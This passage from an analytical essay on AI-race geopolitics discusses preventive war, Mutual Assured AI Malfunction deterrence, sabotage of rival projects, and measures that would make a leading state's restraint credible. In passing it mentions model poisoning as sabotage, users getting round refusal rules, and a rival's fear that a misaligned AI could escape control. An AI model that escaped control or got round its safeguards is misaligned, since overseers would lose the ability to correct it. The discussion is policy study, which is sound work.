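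chance of trampling × chance that the attack prevents it × loss from trampling > cost of attacking

Suppose trampling would cost a country 100 units and an attack would cost it 20, including the risk of nuclear retaliation. If the attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, it looks worthwhile once the country puts the chance of trampling above 40 per cent:

20 / (0.5 × 100) = 40 per cent

Patell and Guest list three doubts that could keep a rival below such a threshold. AI may be unable to give anyone a decisive advantage, the United States may not be on course to get one, and it may not want to use an advantage for trampling. If the rival thinks each doubt has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, given that the ones before it are wrong, the chance of trampling is 12.5 per cent. If new test results remove the first two doubts, the chance rises to 50 per cent and an attack looks worthwhile,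 although American intentions have not changed. The rival could also start a war because of a mistaken belief, for example that an AI could find all its submarines.

In the early 1960s, American officials considered an attack to destroy China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Fear of a shift in power therefore does not always lead to war, even when the threatened country is much stronger.

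Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing creates three dangers for a country: it might lose, it might provoke a war, and everyone might lose control of the AI. Their argument about war starts from an old idea in international relations, that states fight when one grows faster than another. AI could make this worse because it can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger. A government whose networks the other side had secretly penetrated might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

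Rendall and his co-authors also give three reasons why preventive war may be unlikely. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think these reasons would weaken if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race could push a crisis over the island into war. The possibility that politicians will dismiss superintelligence already looks like the weakest of the three reasons, since Washington and Beijing have begun an official dialogue that the American side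 named after it.

### Deterring dominance by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this impulse to attack into a deterrent. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to dominate others through AI because it expects them to disable its project before it succeeds.

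They think this situation may soon exist between major powers whether or not anyone plans it, because AI projects are vulnerable and states already have the means to attack them. They reject the charge that they are calling for attacks, saying that people who analysed mutual assured destruction were not calling for nuclear war. They argue that if states maintain the arrangement carefully, it can discourage destabilising AI projects and prevent escalation.

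*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default. It describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model to make it defective) to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The threat alone might make countries avoid provocative projects.

For a country that is behind, sabotage has an obvious attraction. It can stop an advantage without matching the leader's AI or spending years on countermeasures. But the threat works only if:

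time to notice + time to decide + time to sabotage < time the project stays vulnerable

A rival that needs two months to notice a breakthrough, one to decide and one to act can stop only a project that stays vulnerable for more than four months. That period may end early, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to many places. Sabotage is therefore most effective before training is complete.

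### Can a rival see the project in time?

Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what its chips are doing. A new training method that made every chip ten times as useful might not change how the building looks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proponents of MAIM acknowledge. There may also be many places to watch. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working towards AGI in 37 countries, although very few could afford to train a frontier model.

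To deter a leader, a rival also has to know which actions should trigger a response. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened. AI improves in small steps, and no single step is obviously the start of a bid for dominance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence needs both a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat, and that MAIM in its current form falls short.

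Crossings of the most important red lines would be the hardest to detect. Governments could forbid fully automated AI research, but only people inside the company might know when it had begun. They could instead limit the size of data centres, which satellites can check, but a large data centre may only be answering customers' questions.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues, in reply to critics, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an advantage that nobody could overcome. A superpower in that position would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the paper calls on governments to adopt measures that make such threats stabilising. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that states could simply agree not to threaten one another. It is a weaker answer to the objection about visibility, because a frightened government with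 poor intelligence might still miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

### Could it do enough damage without starting a war?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025). One of them later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons.

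The figures from earlier sections support this for an attack by China. If the United States has nine times as much compute, China would have to disable eight-ninths of it to leave the two countries level. A successful attack on one company's training run might only delay that company by weeks or months, as OpenAI's own failures did in 2026, and other American companies are close behind. In the best-known precedent, the Stuxnet malware destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. Both leading AI powers, unlike Iran at the time, have nuclear weapons with which they could answer a larger attack.

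Sabotage might work better as a way to delay the leader. A rival that needs six months to finish a countermeasure could gain a great deal from a six-month delay, even if it could not stop the leader for good. But it could probably surprise the leader this way only once or twice before the leader repaired its defences.

To keep attacks from escalating, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make clear in advance which steps they would take, and build data centres far from cities. But the milder steps, such as cyberattacks, depend on weak computer security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are open to carefully designed deterrence, warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would have to rely on missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Amodei and Parrack both want American companies to protect their models much better. Most measures that prevent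 theft would also prevent sabotage, so better protection would leave states with only the most dangerous threats.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend the opposite of vulnerability. They draw on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. In the calculation above, resilience lowers the chance that an attack would prevent trampling. If that chance falls from 50 to 20 per cent, an attack never looks worthwhile, even to a rival that is certain of being trampled:

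20 / (0.2 × 100) = 100 per cent

Resilience could therefore prevent a war, but it would also remove one of the rival's few ways of stopping a leader that did intend to dominate. MAIM preserves that option at a greater risk of war. Which is better depends on whether an unnecessary war or an unopposed leader is the greater danger, and nobody has good estimates of either.

### Why a promise is hard to believe

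Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could instead convince its adversaries that it would not trample them, even if AI made that easy. They think this would serve American interests because a war with China would be terrible for the United States even if it won. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning.

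The promise would have to come from the government even though companies build the models. Adversaries may not distinguish the companies from the government. For example, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's ability as part of American state power.

Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. First, it has to hold after the United States has become much stronger, when penalties that seem large now might seem trivial. Second, intentions can change if a new president takes office or the same one becomes more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

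Patell and Guest use a simple game to test different kinds of promise. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leader makes its promise, the rival decides whether to attack, and if there is no attack the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader will keep a promise that carries a penalty for breaking it only if:

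penalty ≥ gain from dominance

If dominance is worth 100 to the leader and the penalty for breaking its word is 10, the leader gains 90 by breaking it. A penalty of 120 would leave the leader 20 worse off, so it would do better to keep its word.

Many of the signals that states normally use would fail this test. A government might spend heavily to show goodwill, but the money is gone whether or not it later breaks its promise, so the spending gives it no reason to keep the promise. An aggressive leader would also spend the money to avoid an early attack. Only a leader that breaks its word would damage its reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a country that dominated the world would need others' trust less.

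### What could make it more believable

Patell and Guest assess some measures that the United States could begin soon and others that depend on technology or political conditions that do not yet exist. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | How it would restrain the leader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Gives rivals regular evidence of American intentions | Talk is cheap |
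| Rules in AI models | Models refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users often get round such rules, and anyone with the weights can remove them |
| War powers | The president must consult Congress before a first strike | An attack using AI may be secret or very short |
| Escrow | Another country holds American assets and can seize or destroy them | The leader might take them back by force |
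| Active shields | Weapons that work only in response to an attack | Either side might deceive the sensors |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike triggers the loss of the attacker's own key systems | A false alarm could cripple an innocent country |

The war-powers measure is the most ordinary, but its wording would matter. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons or malware could involve no members of the armed forces and be over within a week. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, which currently allow a president to tell only a few congressional leaders about an operation.

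Unbreakable rules inside AI models would give a much stronger assurance, because the leader could not use its models for trampling at all. Patell and Guest see several obstacles besides those in the table. A rival would have to be sure that the United States had no secret models without the rules. A model that obeyed the rules might still help build a successor without them, or discover a new material that engineers later used in a weapon. Blocking all such research would mean giving up much of the benefit of AI.

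Escrow is among the more promising ideas, because it puts concrete assets at risk instead of a reputation. Returning the assets after a fixed period would fail, since an aggressive leader could wait to get them back and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using chips, which the United States could keep in another country indefinitely and still use over the internet. The host could seize or destroy them as soon as the United States broke its promise.

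The United States would have to keep an enormous share of its chips abroad. With nine times China's compute, it could lose a third of its chips and still have six times as much as China. It would have to keep eight-ninths of them abroad for their loss to leave the two countries level. This resembles the exchange of data centres in Plan A, except that only one country would take the risk. Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like it today.

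Active shields would be easier to trust if the restriction were simple, such as a missile disabling itself on entering a certain country's airspace. That depends only on the missile's location, whereas determining whether an enemy has attacked means interpreting evidence that both sides have reasons to falsify. Rivals would still need to check that the restricted weapons made up most of the American arsenal. Automatic degradation has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Diplomats could argue about those sanctions for weeks, but a switch that cut power to military data centres would have to respond correctly at once.

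Patell and Guest do not expect any single measure to satisfy a rival that is certain the United States both will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival with doubts. In the earlier example, the rival had become sure the advantage was coming and put the chance of trampling at 50 per cent, above the 40 per cent at which an attack looked worthwhile. If several modest measures together lowered that chance to 35 per cent, an attack would no longer look worthwhile. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rival expected to catch up.

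That would prevent a war but might not prevent dominance, since a 35 per cent chance of trampling is still very high. If the rival's fears are correct, only measures that remove the leader's ability to trample, or ensure that trampling would do the leader more harm than good, would protect the rival. Those measures would also take the longest to build, and a government hoping to dominate would be least willing to accept them.

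### Fear of losing control

Even if a rival fully believed the leading state's promise of restraint, it might still sabotage that state's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that a state might do this because it fears misaligned AI, whatever the other government intends. For example, China could fully believe an American president's promise and still expect the AI to escape.

This is the third danger in Rendall and his co-authors' argument. Officials who consider defeat by a rival unacceptable might tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall and his co-authors also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a large lead and spend part of it on safety, because it assumes that China would not attack before the lead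 was complete.

They think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke it to start. They also propose that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no state benefits if its rival's AI escapes. The United States did something similar when it gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would reduce one motive for attack and could begin without a treaty. But it would not narrow the leader's advantage, and might enlarge it by making powerful AI safe enough to use.

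### More warning or a longer danger?

Backing up a promise can take much longer than carrying out a threat. A state that has already planted malware could carry out a threat within days of deciding to. Congress might need months to change the law on war powers. Building an American data centre abroad for escrow would take about one to five and a half years by Sytsma's figures, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate of several years for chips that could enforce limits on what a model can do. A leader that starts work on its promises only after a breakthrough will probably have little to back them up.

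Pacing can provide some of this time. In the example from the section on slowing research, the leader needed five months of research after its breakthrough. If the project is vulnerable only during those months, a rival that needs four months to notice, decide and act has one month to spare. If the research takes three times as long, the rival has 11 months to spare.

But the same slowdown prolongs the period in which a frightened rival might attack. Suppose the risk of war is 1 per cent in each month of research. The total risk is then:

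- 5 months: 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 per cent
- 15 months: 1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 14 per cent

A threefold slowdown reduces the total risk only if it cuts the monthly risk by more than about two-thirds. If governments used the extra time for inspections and escrow, and the monthly risk fell to 0.2 per cent, the total risk over 15 months would be about 3 per cent.

A rival would also need to see that research had slowed, and current American proposals would give it little evidence of that. The evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies would not report to Beijing. If a company also delays releasing its models, foreign governments get their evidence later and lose some of the time that pacing gives them. Each wait Amodei proposes between models is shorter than the four months in the example. Over several generations, the waits might add up to enough time if companies announced when each wait began and let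 foreign inspectors verify it.

Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips and blocking distillation during a slowdown, but doing so could also raise the monthly risk. China would be behind the United States for longer while losing the means to catch up, and it would have little evidence that the United States would not use its lead.
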